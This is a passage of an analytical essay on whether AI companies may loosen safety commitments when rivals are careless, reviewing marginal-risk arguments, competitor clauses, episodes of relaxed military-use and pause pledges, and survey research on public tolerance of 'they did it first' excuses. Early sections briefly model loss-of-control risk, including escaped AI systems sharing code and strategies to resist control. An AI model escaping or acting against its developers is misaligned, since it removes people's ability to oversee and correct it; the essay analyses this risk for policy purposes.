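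When the risk is accidental harm, the availability of another dangerous product hardly matters. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice or encourages a suicidal user harms the people who use it. A company that drops its protections therefore puts its own customers at risk, even if a competitor's customers were already exposed. Total harm grows with the number of people using poorly protected models.

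One possible exception is a company whose strict safeguards are driving customers to a more careless rival. Relaxing the safeguards slightly might reduce total harm by keeping those customers. The company would need evidence that people were leaving because of the safeguards, and the rival's carelessness alone doesn't show that.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it. Suppose that each model with weak safeguards has a 1 percent chance of causing such a disaster, and that these chances are independent. The chance that neither of two models causes one is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so the second company's model almost doubles the chance of at least one disaster, from 1 percent to 1.99 percent. With six such models, the chance is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 percent.

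Real risks may not be independent. If a shared flaw would make both models fail in the same circumstances, the second model adds little risk. But Williams and colleagues worry that several escaped models could exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any of them would be alone.

*Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares AI developers to a careless virus laboratory with a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second careless laboratory would not make the first one's leaks harmless.

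Matching a rival does add little risk when the total risk is already very high. In the discussion of that post, one participant raised the case of three developers who each have an independent 80 percent chance of causing a disaster. Two of them together produce a 96 percent chance, and the third raises it to 99.2 percent, so each can truthfully say that it adds only about three percentage points. But if all three held back, the danger from them would disappear. A developer's marginal risk may therefore be small only because the others have already made disaster very likely.

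There are also fewer possible baselines for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates marginal risk by first estimating how much harm people would do without language models, using historical cases where possible. This works for cyberattacks, which people carried out long before chatbots, but it is harder to apply to loss of control, because that danger didn't exist before AI systems did.

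### Fixed and moving baselines

Even when each matching move adds little risk, the increases can accumulate. Suppose six companies release models one after another, and each accepts a 5 percent increase over the level of risk it finds. Total risk ends up about 34 percent higher (1.05⁶ ≈ 1.34), although no company accepted an increase of more than 5 percent. If all six had to keep total risk within 5 percent of the original level, the first release would use the whole allowance.

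Percentages can also hide the amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating the added risk in absolute terms, such as expected deaths.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this gradual accumulation "risk creep". Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes a trade-off between two kinds of baseline. A fixed historical baseline, such as the state of the world in 2023, gives everyone a clear and consistent standard. But it could hold back a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the real world, including some unrelated to AI. A baseline that moves with the market accounts for those changes,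 but it permits risk creep, and one irresponsible release can shift it for everybody.

One objection to a fixed baseline is that the world changes, which is a good reason to revise a safety standard. Better vaccines, for example, might make some biological threats less serious than they were in 2023. The other objection is that a fixed baseline puts the company at a competitive disadvantage, but that doesn't show that a moving baseline is any safer.

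Older industries set their safety baselines differently. European transport regulators also use a comparison, but they require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art, so the standard rises as the best systems improve. Under a competitor clause, by contrast, the least careful developer can set the standard. American aviation uses a fixed limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives that limit for failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing, which should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a competitor's crashes do not relax it.

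AI developers have no shared baseline for measuring marginal risk, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that they do not consistently specify which one they use. A baseline of existing models could easily let the risk from AI grow exponentially, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Including the models that rivals are expected to release in the baseline would be even worse. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that every company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

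As one remedy, the Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers promise safeguards at least as strict as the current industry baseline and share enough information for others to check. This would discourage a company from falling below its peers, but it wouldn't stop them all from lowering their safeguards together. Publishing absolute risk alongside marginal risk would at least make that decline visible. Anthropic has promised to do this in its Risk Reports, acknowledging significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is relatively small. Ziosi and colleagues still list measuring accumulating risk across the industry as an open problem.

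### Where the argument holds

The futility argument is most convincing for protection against theft when an equally capable model is already public, which is the case Google DeepMind's clause covers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison with public models, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use the comparison to justify weakening other safeguards.

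The argument can also hold for misuse if attackers already know about the rival's model, can easily run it, and would gain nothing from a second one. Even then, it covers only the help that both models give. A company whose model can also design a new weapon cannot justify relaxing its safeguards by citing a rival's model that only explains an old one. The argument also fails if the rival keeps its model in-house, because outside attackers cannot use that model unless somebody steals it. OpenAI's clause covers in-house models too, so in those cases the limit on relaxing safeguards must come mostly from the clause's condition on overall risk.

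For accidents and loss of control, a rival's carelessness is usually a reason for more caution, because each additional unsafe model brings new victims or another chance of disaster. A company might still be justified in continuing to develop such models if a long pause would let a more dangerous developer take the lead. But it would be increasing risk now in the hope of reducing it later, so it could not honestly tell the public that its decision made no difference.

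## Did labs relax commitments in answer to a rival's breach?

Between January 2024 and April 2026, leading AI companies loosened their limits on military use, weakened promises to pause, and released some models without a safety report. They often mentioned competition when they did so, but none of them justified these changes by naming a rival that had already broken a promise.

It can be hard to tell from the outside why a company relaxed a safety commitment. It may be responding to a rival's breach, or acting in advance because it expects its rivals to be careless. It may also have reasons of its own, such as a contract it wants or a promise it has found too expensive to keep, and would have made the same change even if its rivals had behaved perfectly. These motives can mix, so both what a company said and when it acted matter in judging why it made the change.

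### Limits on military use

Limits on military use cover who may use a model and for what, so they differ somewhat from promises about testing or pausing. They are a useful test because three companies dropped similar limits within about thirteen months, as would be expected if each were matching the one before it.

OpenAI was the first to relax its limits on military use. In January 2024, according to the timeline in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), it quietly removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, but kept a ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use so that American government agencies, defence contractors and close allies could use its Llama models. In February 2025, Google deleted from its AI Principles its 2018 promise not to pursue weapons, or surveillance that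 violates international norms.

All three companies talked about rival countries. OpenAI has cited adversaries that are building AI into their own systems. Meta said it wanted the United States and its allies to have the best tools to defend themselves. Google pointed to a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI. Neither Meta nor Google gave OpenAI's earlier change as a reason.

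OpenAI's change is also hard to call a breach. OpenAI rewrote a usage policy that it was free to rewrite, and the military partnerships in the timeline came afterwards. People who relied on the old policy may feel let down, but changing a rule openly and then acting on the new one is different from secretly ignoring it.

Google's history is the worst fit for the idea that labs relaxed their commitments to match a rival. In 2018, after thousands of employees objected to its work on military drone footage, Google let that contract lapse and dropped out of bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. By 2021, Google and Amazon had signed a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud and AI services to the Israeli government and military, and in December 2022 Google won a place on a new $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Google was therefore returning to defence work well before OpenAI changed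 its policy, so OpenAI's change can't have started that return, though it may have made it easier for Google to delete its 2018 promise.

The companies also shared a customer in the Pentagon, which on 14 July 2025 awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. A buyer that large gives every company a reason to drop its limits, whatever the others do. Competition probably added to the pressure, since a company that stayed out would lose contracts to its rivals, but wanting a share of a market is an ordinary commercial motive rather than a response to a rival's breach.

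### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI's original framework let it deploy a model only if the risk score after safeguards was "medium" or below. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced this rule with its High and Critical levels and added its competitor clause.

In April 2025, OpenAI made its safety promise depend partly on what its rivals do. It added a clause anticipating that a rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, though it must wait for a real case before using it. OpenAI did not say that any rival had yet done this, and as far as anyone outside the company knows, none had met the clause's conditions.

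### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually accompany a major release with a system card or model card that describes how they tested the model and what they found. In 2025, several came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August.

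Google described its release as experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Both companies were arguing that the usual practice did not apply, or did not apply yet, an argument that does not require mentioning rivals. The safety commitments that many developers signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul left room for this argument, because they call for public transparency about how companies carry them out but set no deadline for a report on any particular model.

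It is more plausible here than in the other episodes that a company silently matched its rivals' lapses, because a company can delay a report without telling anyone but has to publish a new policy to change an old one. Someone at xAI may well have noticed that Google and OpenAI had faced few consequences for their delays. There is no public evidence that anyone did, and three companies hurrying to release models would have produced the same pattern independently.

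### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause is the most important of these episodes, because the promise was explicit and a senior executive publicly cited competition as a reason for dropping it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026.

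Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME. Futurism quotes him as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". He added that, with AI advancing so fast, the company saw little sense in making "unilateral commitments… if competitors are blazing ahead".

Kaplan was talking here about competitors' speed, not about whether they had broken the rules first. A competitor can blaze ahead while keeping every promise it has made, or without having made any. Kaplan's first remark is the futility argument, which doesn't need a breach either. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

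In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic also makes clear that it was acting in anticipation. It admits that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones press on, "has not yet arisen". This doesn't mean that every rival had kept its word, since one could still have broken smaller promises about testing or disclosure.

When Anthropic announced the new policy, it gave three reasons, none of which was competitors' misconduct. One was a "zone of ambiguity" about biological risk, which Karnofsky called a "grey zone". More testing had not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models are available by the time laboratory trials finish. Without firm evidence, the company found it hard to persuade anyone else to act.

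Anthropic's next reason was that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, whereas it had hoped governments would step in as models became more dangerous. It also said that one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements of its own policy alone. For example, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

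Rivals' behaviour doesn't change how feasible that kind of security is, but it does affect how much a developer loses by waiting for it. If every developer had agreed to stop until the security existed, Anthropic could have waited without falling behind. The complaint is therefore partly about competition, but it would apply even if no competitor had ever broken a promise.

Anthropic said in the announcement that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies had built filters like its own against biological weapons. Giving competitors this credit makes it unlikely that Anthropic was trying to blame them.

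### Karnofsky's reasons

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put more weight on the old policy's design. He argued that it created pressure to judge models safe and also set security targets that Anthropic could not reach in time. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed thieves in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

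Karnofsky contrasted this with the ASL-3 protections. For those, the policy had set a hard but achievable target, which got busy people in many departments to work on filters they might otherwise have neglected. The higher targets came from asking what would make the risk low, with little thought about whether Anthropic could meet them. He concluded that a promise motivates people if they can keep it, but distorts their judgement if they can't.

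This is a reasonable criticism of how Anthropic wrote its promises, but it depends on competition more than it appears to. A company with no rivals could pause until the security work was done. In Karnofsky's view, the requirement was unreasonable largely because of what other developers would do during a pause.

Karnofsky says he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it appeared and two months before OpenAI added its competitor clause. He also says he never thought unilateral promises to pause were a good idea. If his account is right, OpenAI's revision cannot have started the process, though it may have helped people at Anthropic who wanted to finish it. Karnofsky was defending a change he had worked on for his employer, and others at Anthropic may have had different motives.

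Anthropic never publicly used the competitor clause already in its policy, which would have been the obvious tool if a rival's carelessness had been the problem. This is another reason to doubt that it was answering a breach. Karnofsky considered keeping the old policy until the company needed the clause, and thought this would not obviously have been wrong. He leaned against it partly because safety teams needed to know whether to work towards achievable goals or goals that would make risk very low.

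Anthropic had also loosened smaller promises without mentioning competitors. In its record of changes, Anthropic reports that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed and weaker testing. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the list of attackers that those protections had to stop. The earlier list excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, along with any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. A company that is about to be held to a standard has a reason to loosen it, whether or not it has competitors.

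### Refusing the Pentagon

Two days after Anthropic published its new policy, it refused to relax a different commitment under much more direct pressure. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude. On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei published a statement insisting that Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or in fully autonomous weapons.

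Other companies were ready to supply what Anthropic would not. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that xAI's Grok would join the Pentagon's network and promised AI "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". OpenAI announced an agreement to supply classified networks on 28 February, two days after Amodei's statement. By May, Google had also reached a deal for classified work.

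The refusal cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. In early March, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that the government normally reserves for foreign entities and had never before applied to an American company. In a memo, the Pentagon gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 10 March, alleging that the designation was illegal retaliation for protected speech. Despite the designation, the National Security Agency went on to use Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, according to the Future of Life Institute.

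The futility argument implies that Anthropic should have given in, because one company's refusal would not prevent any surveillance if the Pentagon could get a comparable model from someone else. Anthropic refused anyway, in the same week that it used a version of this argument to explain why it would no longer promise to pause.

The difference in what Anthropic stood to lose may explain some of this. A pause could have lasted years and threatened the whole business, while the Pentagon agreement was a two-year prototype contract. But Anthropic also defended the two kinds of promise differently. It said that pausing works only if other developers pause too. It said that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values, and that current models were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. Neither objection weakens when a competitor signs the contract. In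 Bicchieri's terms, Anthropic treated the promise to pause as a social norm and the ban on mass surveillance as something closer to a moral rule.

This firmness should not be overstated, because the limits were narrow. Press reports linked Claude to the targeting of a school in Minab, Iran, that American forces struck in February 2026. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

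OpenAI moved partway towards Anthropic's position. After public criticism of loopholes in its agreement, it added wording under which the military would not intentionally use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The criticism seems to have been the immediate cause. Anthropic's refusal may have helped by showing the public that a company could ask for such a limit, but the order of events doesn't show that it did.

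### The 2026 index

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if redlines are approached". It added that some had cited conditions about competitors.

The institute's staff collected company documents, news reports and test results up to 3 June 2026, and sent a survey to nine companies, five of which replied. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as safety frameworks and current harms. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades. The grades are therefore fairly subjective, but the finding about pauses is more reliable because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a policy.

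Google DeepMind changed its wording in stages. In the first version of its framework, the company wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" if it lacked adequate protections. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" such a hold, and by the third it had dropped the promise. In April 2026, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" at its highest danger level, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" at the next level down.

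The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. The institute contrasts the old rule, under which OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below, with the new framework. But the old score already took safeguards into account, so OpenAI could have deployed a dangerous model whose safeguards brought its score down to medium. Under the new rule it can deploy a High model with sufficient safeguards, so the two rules may differ little in practice. OpenAI also still promises to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The competitor clause weakens OpenAI's commitments more clearly than these changes do.

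Only the evidence on Anthropic and OpenAI mentions competitors. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the institute documents the change in wording but gives no reason for it. Google DeepMind's case suggests that it was not matching a rival, since it dropped its promise to pause and removed the sentence tying its conduct to that of other developers in the same revision.

The institute has also campaigned for restrictions on the most advanced AI. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. It recommends that Anthropic reverse its decision on pausing. In its summary, it says reviewers thought the four companies' retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but in the fuller discussion it attributes those words to one reviewer,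 who was writing about Anthropic. None of this affects the quotations from company policies, and the reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus, the best grade in that area.

### What the order of events can prove

| Episode | What changed | Reason the company gave | Did it name a rival's breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Ban on military use | Later, adversaries' use of AI | No |
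| Meta, November 2024 | Ban on military use of Llama | The best tools for the US and its allies | No |
| Google, February 2025 | Promise not to pursue weapons and some surveillance | Geopolitics and democratic leadership | No |
| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | Promise to pause | None known | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards became partly conditional | Little added risk after a rival's release | No, only a hypothetical one |
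| Google, OpenAI and xAI, March to July 2025 | Safety reports at launch | Experimental release (Google); not a frontier model (OpenAI) | No |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to pause | Ambiguous evidence, politics, unattainable requirements, fast competitors | No |
| Meta, April 2026 | Promises to stop or not release | None known | No |

OpenAI's 2024 policy change did not start Google's return to defence work, which was already under way. If Karnofsky's account is accurate, Anthropic's rewrite was also under way before OpenAI's 2025 revision, so that revision did not start it.

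The order in which companies relaxed their commitments is weak evidence that one caused another to act. Meta loosened its military limits ten months after OpenAI did, but by then both companies faced the same government, customers and worries about China, which could explain both changes.

Anthropic, for example, broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own conduct could depend on other developers', and OpenAI added a competitor clause that April. The companies may have been copying one another, or they may all have taken up a suggestion from METR, which helped develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. METR had suggested from the start that developers leave themselves some flexibility in case less careful rivals pressed ahead. Even if the companies were copying one another, they were copying a way of writing a policy, which they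 could do without anyone having broken a promise.

The evidence that a company relaxed a commitment in response to a rival's breach would be stronger if the company named the breach, relaxed only the corresponding safeguard, and restored it when the rival restored its own. Internal documents showing that managers discussed the rival's lapse before deciding would be better still, but none are public for any of these episodes.

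Companies' statements about their motives are not conclusive either. A company may exaggerate the role of competition because it is a more flattering reason than profit. It might also avoid accusing a rival because it fears a lawsuit or has lapses of its own that it would rather not discuss. Some of these changes may therefore have been responses to a rival's breach that nobody admitted to. But the public can only accept or reject the excuse companies give, and so far that excuse has mostly been a prediction about what competitors will do.

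## Does the public excuse those who break a rule second?

A company that could point to a rival's actual breach would seem to have a better excuse than one that only predicts a breach. Political scientists have tested how well the excuse of an actual breach works for parties and governments. In a typical experiment, everyone reads about somebody breaking a rule, and half of them, chosen at random, also read that a rival broke it first. The difference between the two groups' answers therefore shows how much the earlier breach matters to them.

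In politics, trade and war, people are usually more tolerant of a breach when another party broke the rule first, though in politics most still don't call the second breach justified. On climate change, an earlier breach makes almost no difference. AI safety has something in common with each of these subjects, so it helps to know why the results differ.

### Gerrymandering, court packing and banned rallies

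Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, described several political manoeuvres to 1,500 Americans in July 2023: a party redrawing electoral districts to win more seats (gerrymandering), a party expanding the courts to appoint friendly judges (court packing), a governor ignoring court rulings against the governor's own policies, and a governor banning extreme groups on the opposing side from holding rallies. For each manoeuvre, a random half of the respondents also learned of an earlier breach by the other side. The researchers named no real party, because mentioning Democrats or Republicans might have reminded all respondents of existing grievances.

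The table gives the share of respondents who called each act "somewhat" or "very" justified or democratic.

| Act | Justified, no earlier breach mentioned | Justified, after a rival's breach | Democratic, no earlier breach mentioned | Democratic, after a rival's breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerrymandering | 24% | 37% | 29% | 36% |
| Court packing | 31% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| Ignoring court rulings | 24% | 32% | 31% | 34% |

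For the banned rallies, the earlier breach raised the share who saw the ban as justified by only about four points.

Most respondents did not accept the excuse. Even for gerrymandering, where it worked best, 63 percent did not call the second party's conduct justified, compared with 76 percent without the excuse. The excuse therefore persuaded roughly one in six of those who would otherwise have withheld approval. For court packing and ignoring the courts, it persuaded about one in ten.

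The governor who ignores the courts is the closest of these cases to a company defending itself. The governor told respondents that the rulings were illegitimate because the other party had packed the courts. The excuse still gained eight points, although the governor had a stake in it and the other party's breach was of a different kind.

Lupu and colleagues give retribution, restoring a fair balance, and deterrence as reasons why people might accept such an excuse. Their experiment doesn't show which of these the respondents had in mind. They also suggest that many people may have only a vague idea of what counts as democratic, and so conclude that something must be acceptable when they see both parties do it. Those people would see the second breach as normal rather than as a response to the first.

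In two of the scenarios, hearing of an earlier breach clearly changed only independents' views. It made them 13 percentage points more likely to call court packing justified and 14 points more likely to call a ban on left-wing rallies justified, while the views of Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly. Independents had started out stricter, and the excuse brought them to about where party supporters already were. These estimates are less precise than those for the whole sample, because only 27 percent of the sample were independents. But most people presumably feel nothing like party loyalty towards an AI company, so independents are the better guide to how the public would judge one.

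### Weaker results outside the United States

The same researchers ran a similar experiment in December 2023 with 1,016 people in Colombia and 1,002 in Peru, where only 13 and 9 percent of people identify with a party. They left out gerrymandering, which had produced the largest effect in the United States. Among people without a party, Colombians judged court packing both more justified and more democratic if an opposition government had done it earlier. Peruvians leaned the same way, but the difference could have been chance. When a president ignored the courts after an earlier breach by the opposition, Colombians found this more justified but not clearly more democratic, while Peruvians found it more democratic but not clearly more justified. An earlier breach made no clear difference to opinions of banning rallies in either country.

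Lupu and colleagues suggest that the scenarios may be less familiar to people in Colombia and Peru, and that politicians there use the "they did it first" argument less. In the United States, each of the two fixed parties has an obvious rival to blame. If this explanation is right, the excuse works better on people who have heard it often.

In a separate 2023 survey of 15 Latin American countries, interviewers asked whether politicians may act "at the margin of the law" if politicians on the other side do so. Agreement ranged from 28 percent in Colombia to 60 percent in El Salvador, with majorities in seven countries. About as many people in each country agreed that politicians may do the same "to deliver on promises to the people", and the two answers differed significantly only in Panama. So although these respondents seem much more forgiving than the Americans, a politician with no rival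 to blame might do just as well by pointing to results.

### When one's own party retaliates

People seem to respond strongly to their opponents' lapses when judging their own side. *When they go low, we kick them* found, in survey experiments with 4,040 people in England and 4,084 in the United States, that people who had read about undemocratic conduct by their political opponents were twice as likely to endorse it by their own party. In an earlier version of the research, Janssen and Kern found a similar effect among 3,810 people in the United Kingdom. Most people could still be opposed after a doubling, for example if support rose from 10 to 20 percent.

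Respondents who intensely disliked the other side were no more inclined to retaliate than anyone else. Many of the 907 people who explained their answers in writing saw retaliation as morally necessary to restore fairness and protect democracy. In Green's terms, they were justifying retaliation, since they didn't think their party had done anything that needed an excuse.

A false belief about the other side can also loosen people's standards. In *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, partisans answered seven questions about their opponents' commitment to democracy and were told after each answer what their opponents really thought. Compared with people who got no feedback, they became less likely to think the other side would undermine democracy and less willing to undermine it themselves. AI companies often cite what their rivals are going to do, and an exaggerated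 forecast may have some of the same effect as a real breach. Correcting the forecast may undo some of that effect.

### Tariffs

Tariffs are an easy case for retaliation because they hit the offender's own exporters. Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public responses to foreign protectionism*, surveyed about 3,000 Chinese internet users on each of three occasions during the trade war with the United States. They asked what China should do about trade barriers, on a scale from 0 (raise them a lot) to 10 (lower them a lot), and reminded some respondents that the United States had been raising its own.

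In April 2019, when relations were improving, the reminder doubled the share who wanted higher barriers, from 13 to 26 percent. By July and August, after the two countries had sharply escalated the conflict, 53 percent wanted higher barriers even without a reminder, and 68 percent with one. In the spring of 2021, under a new American president, the reminder raised the share from 52 to 70 percent. The effect also appeared in Argentina, which faced new American tariffs in December 2019. A similar reminder, given to half of 1,216 respondents there, reduced support for freer trade by 7.6 percentage points.

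Some respondents in the second Chinese survey also learned that retaliatory tariffs would violate World Trade Organization rules. This information roughly halved the effect of the reminder. People who want to retaliate seem to care whether they would be breaking a rule themselves, but not enough to stop wanting to retaliate.

The Chinese respondents also turned against trade in general, not just trade with the United States. In the 2021 survey, support for open trade fell by 0.90 points on the ten-point scale, but only about 9 percent of that fall came from changed attitudes to trade with the United States. Steinberg and Tan attribute much of the rest to generalised reciprocity, meaning that people treated badly by one party become less cooperative towards everyone. Laboratory experiments have often found this. If it applied to AI safety, one company's breach might lower the standard people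 expect of companies that weren't involved.

The 9 percent figure is less secure than the overall effect. Respondents who got no reminder rated trade with the United States at only 2.6 out of 10, which left little room for that rating to fall. The order of the questions may also have understated the role of attitudes to the United States, though Steinberg and Tan calculate that their share would probably still be below 40 percent. Respondents were not asked about trade with any other named country. Some may have concluded from the American tariffs that relying on foreign markets was risky, without wishing to punish other countries.

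### Prisoners of war

The laws of war are a harder test of the excuse, because they often forbid retaliation in kind. In survey experiments in the United States, Chu (2019), in *A Clash of Norms?*, found that people's preferences about the treatment of prisoners of war depended on how the enemy behaved. The effect was largest among those who believed that the United States had a legal commitment to treat prisoners humanely. They seem to have understood that commitment as reciprocal. The public may well read a company's safety promise the same way, even if it contains no conditions.

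Earlier experiments had found no such effect, which Chu attributes to their comparison groups, who were told nothing about the enemy. If those respondents already assumed that the enemy abused its prisoners, telling other respondents so would make no difference. The same could happen with AI, since news that one developer has cut corners on safety would not change the views of someone who thinks they all do.

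In another survey experiment, *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* (Chilton, 2015) found "qualified support" for the idea that democracies may comply with the laws of war when they expect reciprocity.

These results don't mean that people want restraint to end with the enemy's first violation. The Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* distinguishes specific reciprocity, an immediate exchange of like for like, from diffuse reciprocity, a broader expectation that good conduct will pay off over time. If a country expects its allies and other states to respect it for treating prisoners well, it has a reason to keep treating them well even if the enemy doesn't.

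Surveys on this subject can also affect the opinions they measure. *Breaking Bad* reports that after a survey asked Americans their preference about war crimes, they had a worse understanding of their country's legal and ethical obligations in war. Reading about earlier survey results could increase their support for such crimes. Asking the question may suggest that the matter is open, so the level of support in any one survey is less reliable than the difference between its randomly chosen groups.

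### Judging other people's wars

People are stricter when neither side is their own. In 2019, researchers described a fictional civil war to 6,258 people in France, the United Kingdom and the United States. They randomly varied whether the government was following or violating the laws of war, and separately whether the rebels were. A side's violations lowered approval of how it was fighting by 0.09 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the side and the country.

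A side gained little approval when its opponent committed violations. The largest gain, and the only statistically significant one, was about 0.03, in French respondents' approval of the government when the rebels were breaking the law. The damage from a side's own violations was not significantly smaller when its opponent was committing violations too.

Respondents didn't learn which side had started, and neither side claimed to be retaliating, so this doesn't quite test the "they did it first" excuse. But it does show that people can judge each side on its own conduct even when the other side is just as bad. In this respect, members of the public reading about two AI companies are more like the French and British respondents than like Americans thinking about captured American soldiers.

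### Climate change

*Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) found little public support for matching other countries' inaction on climate change, even though countries have an obvious excuse to do so. No country can stop climate change alone, and every country can benefit from the efforts of others.

In 2009, pollsters asked people in the United States and 12 European countries whether their side should do as much as it could against climate change even if others did less, or only as much as others did. On average, 79 percent chose the first answer, and no more than 39 percent chose the second in any country. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86 percent wanted their country to act whether or not the others reached an agreement, while 8 percent wanted it to act only if there was an agreement.

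Tingley and Tomz then asked 708 Americans what the United States should do if most other countries used more fossil fuel, less, or the same amount. They scored the answers from −100 (use a lot more) to 100 (use a lot less). The average was 53 if other countries changed nothing, 64 if they cut their use slightly and over 70 if they cut it a lot, but it did not fall if they used more. When the scenario changed from no change to a small increase, 7 percent of respondents wanted the United States to do less to limit its own use and 9 percent wanted it to do more, often to make up for the damage. The sample leaned heavily towards Democrats, but independents and Republicans answered in much the same way.

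In a further experiment, respondents were willing to punish a country for breaking a promise, but few wanted to do so by burning more fossil fuel. The country had said it would use less fossil fuel, then used far more and refused all efforts to cut back. Respondents could choose any number of responses. Only 3 percent wanted the United States to burn more fuel itself, while 48 percent wanted it to criticise the country publicly and 37 percent wanted it to cut off trade. When the country had made its promise in a treaty, support rose to 59 percent for criticism and 51 percent for cutting off trade, but was only 2 percent for burning more fuel.

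A survey respondent can support climate action without paying for it. Tingley and Tomz found that people who expected higher energy prices were at least as willing to act alone as people who didn't. But expecting higher prices is easier than paying them, and people's cooperation depends more on what others do when they have something of their own to give up. *Who Cooperates?* reports on surveys in which 8,500 people in the United States and three European countries played a public goods game. Each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. People contributed more when the researchers led them to expect more from others, and almost half followed a conditional strategy. Many people may want their government to act alone without being willing to do so themselves.

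### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers asked, since people may forgive an act they would not have recommended. Lupu and colleagues asked whether something a politician had already done was justified, while Tingley and Tomz asked what the United States should do next.

That can't be the whole explanation, because answers also vary by subject when the question stays the same. *Individuals or Issues?* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer 2019) reports a February 2018 survey that asked 1,851 Americans and 1,850 Germans about a country that had agreed to cooperate with theirs in one of eight areas. The survey randomly varied the area, whether the country had kept the agreement, and other facts about the country, such as whether it was a democracy. Respondents said whether their own country should end the cooperation, and whether it should do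 what the other country had done (or, if the other country had complied, what a violator would have done).

Support for retaliation in kind was highest for trade and foreign investment. The odds that a respondent favored retaliating, rather than doing the opposite of what the other country did, were about 65 percent higher for trade than for torture, 40 percent higher for investment and 30 percent higher for nuclear weapons. The odds for the environment, refugees, political repression and biological and chemical weapons were not clearly different from those for torture. Respondents' willingness to end cooperation with a country that had broken its word varied much less across areas.

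The results for trade and investment probably exaggerate the desire to retaliate. Respondents were also much more willing to restrict trade with a country that had kept its agreement, so some may favor tariffs regardless of what the other country does.

Even so, the overall pattern makes sense if people consider who the response will hurt. A tariff hurts the country that broke the agreement, and gerrymandering takes seats from the party that did it first. Burning more coal hurts everyone, including the survey respondents, and torture and biological weapons hurt people who had no part in the breach. This may also explain why rally bans produced some of the weakest effects in all three countries that Lupu and colleagues studied, since a governor who bans rallies takes away a right shared by ordinary people rather than taking back an advantage, as a party does when it redraws districts.

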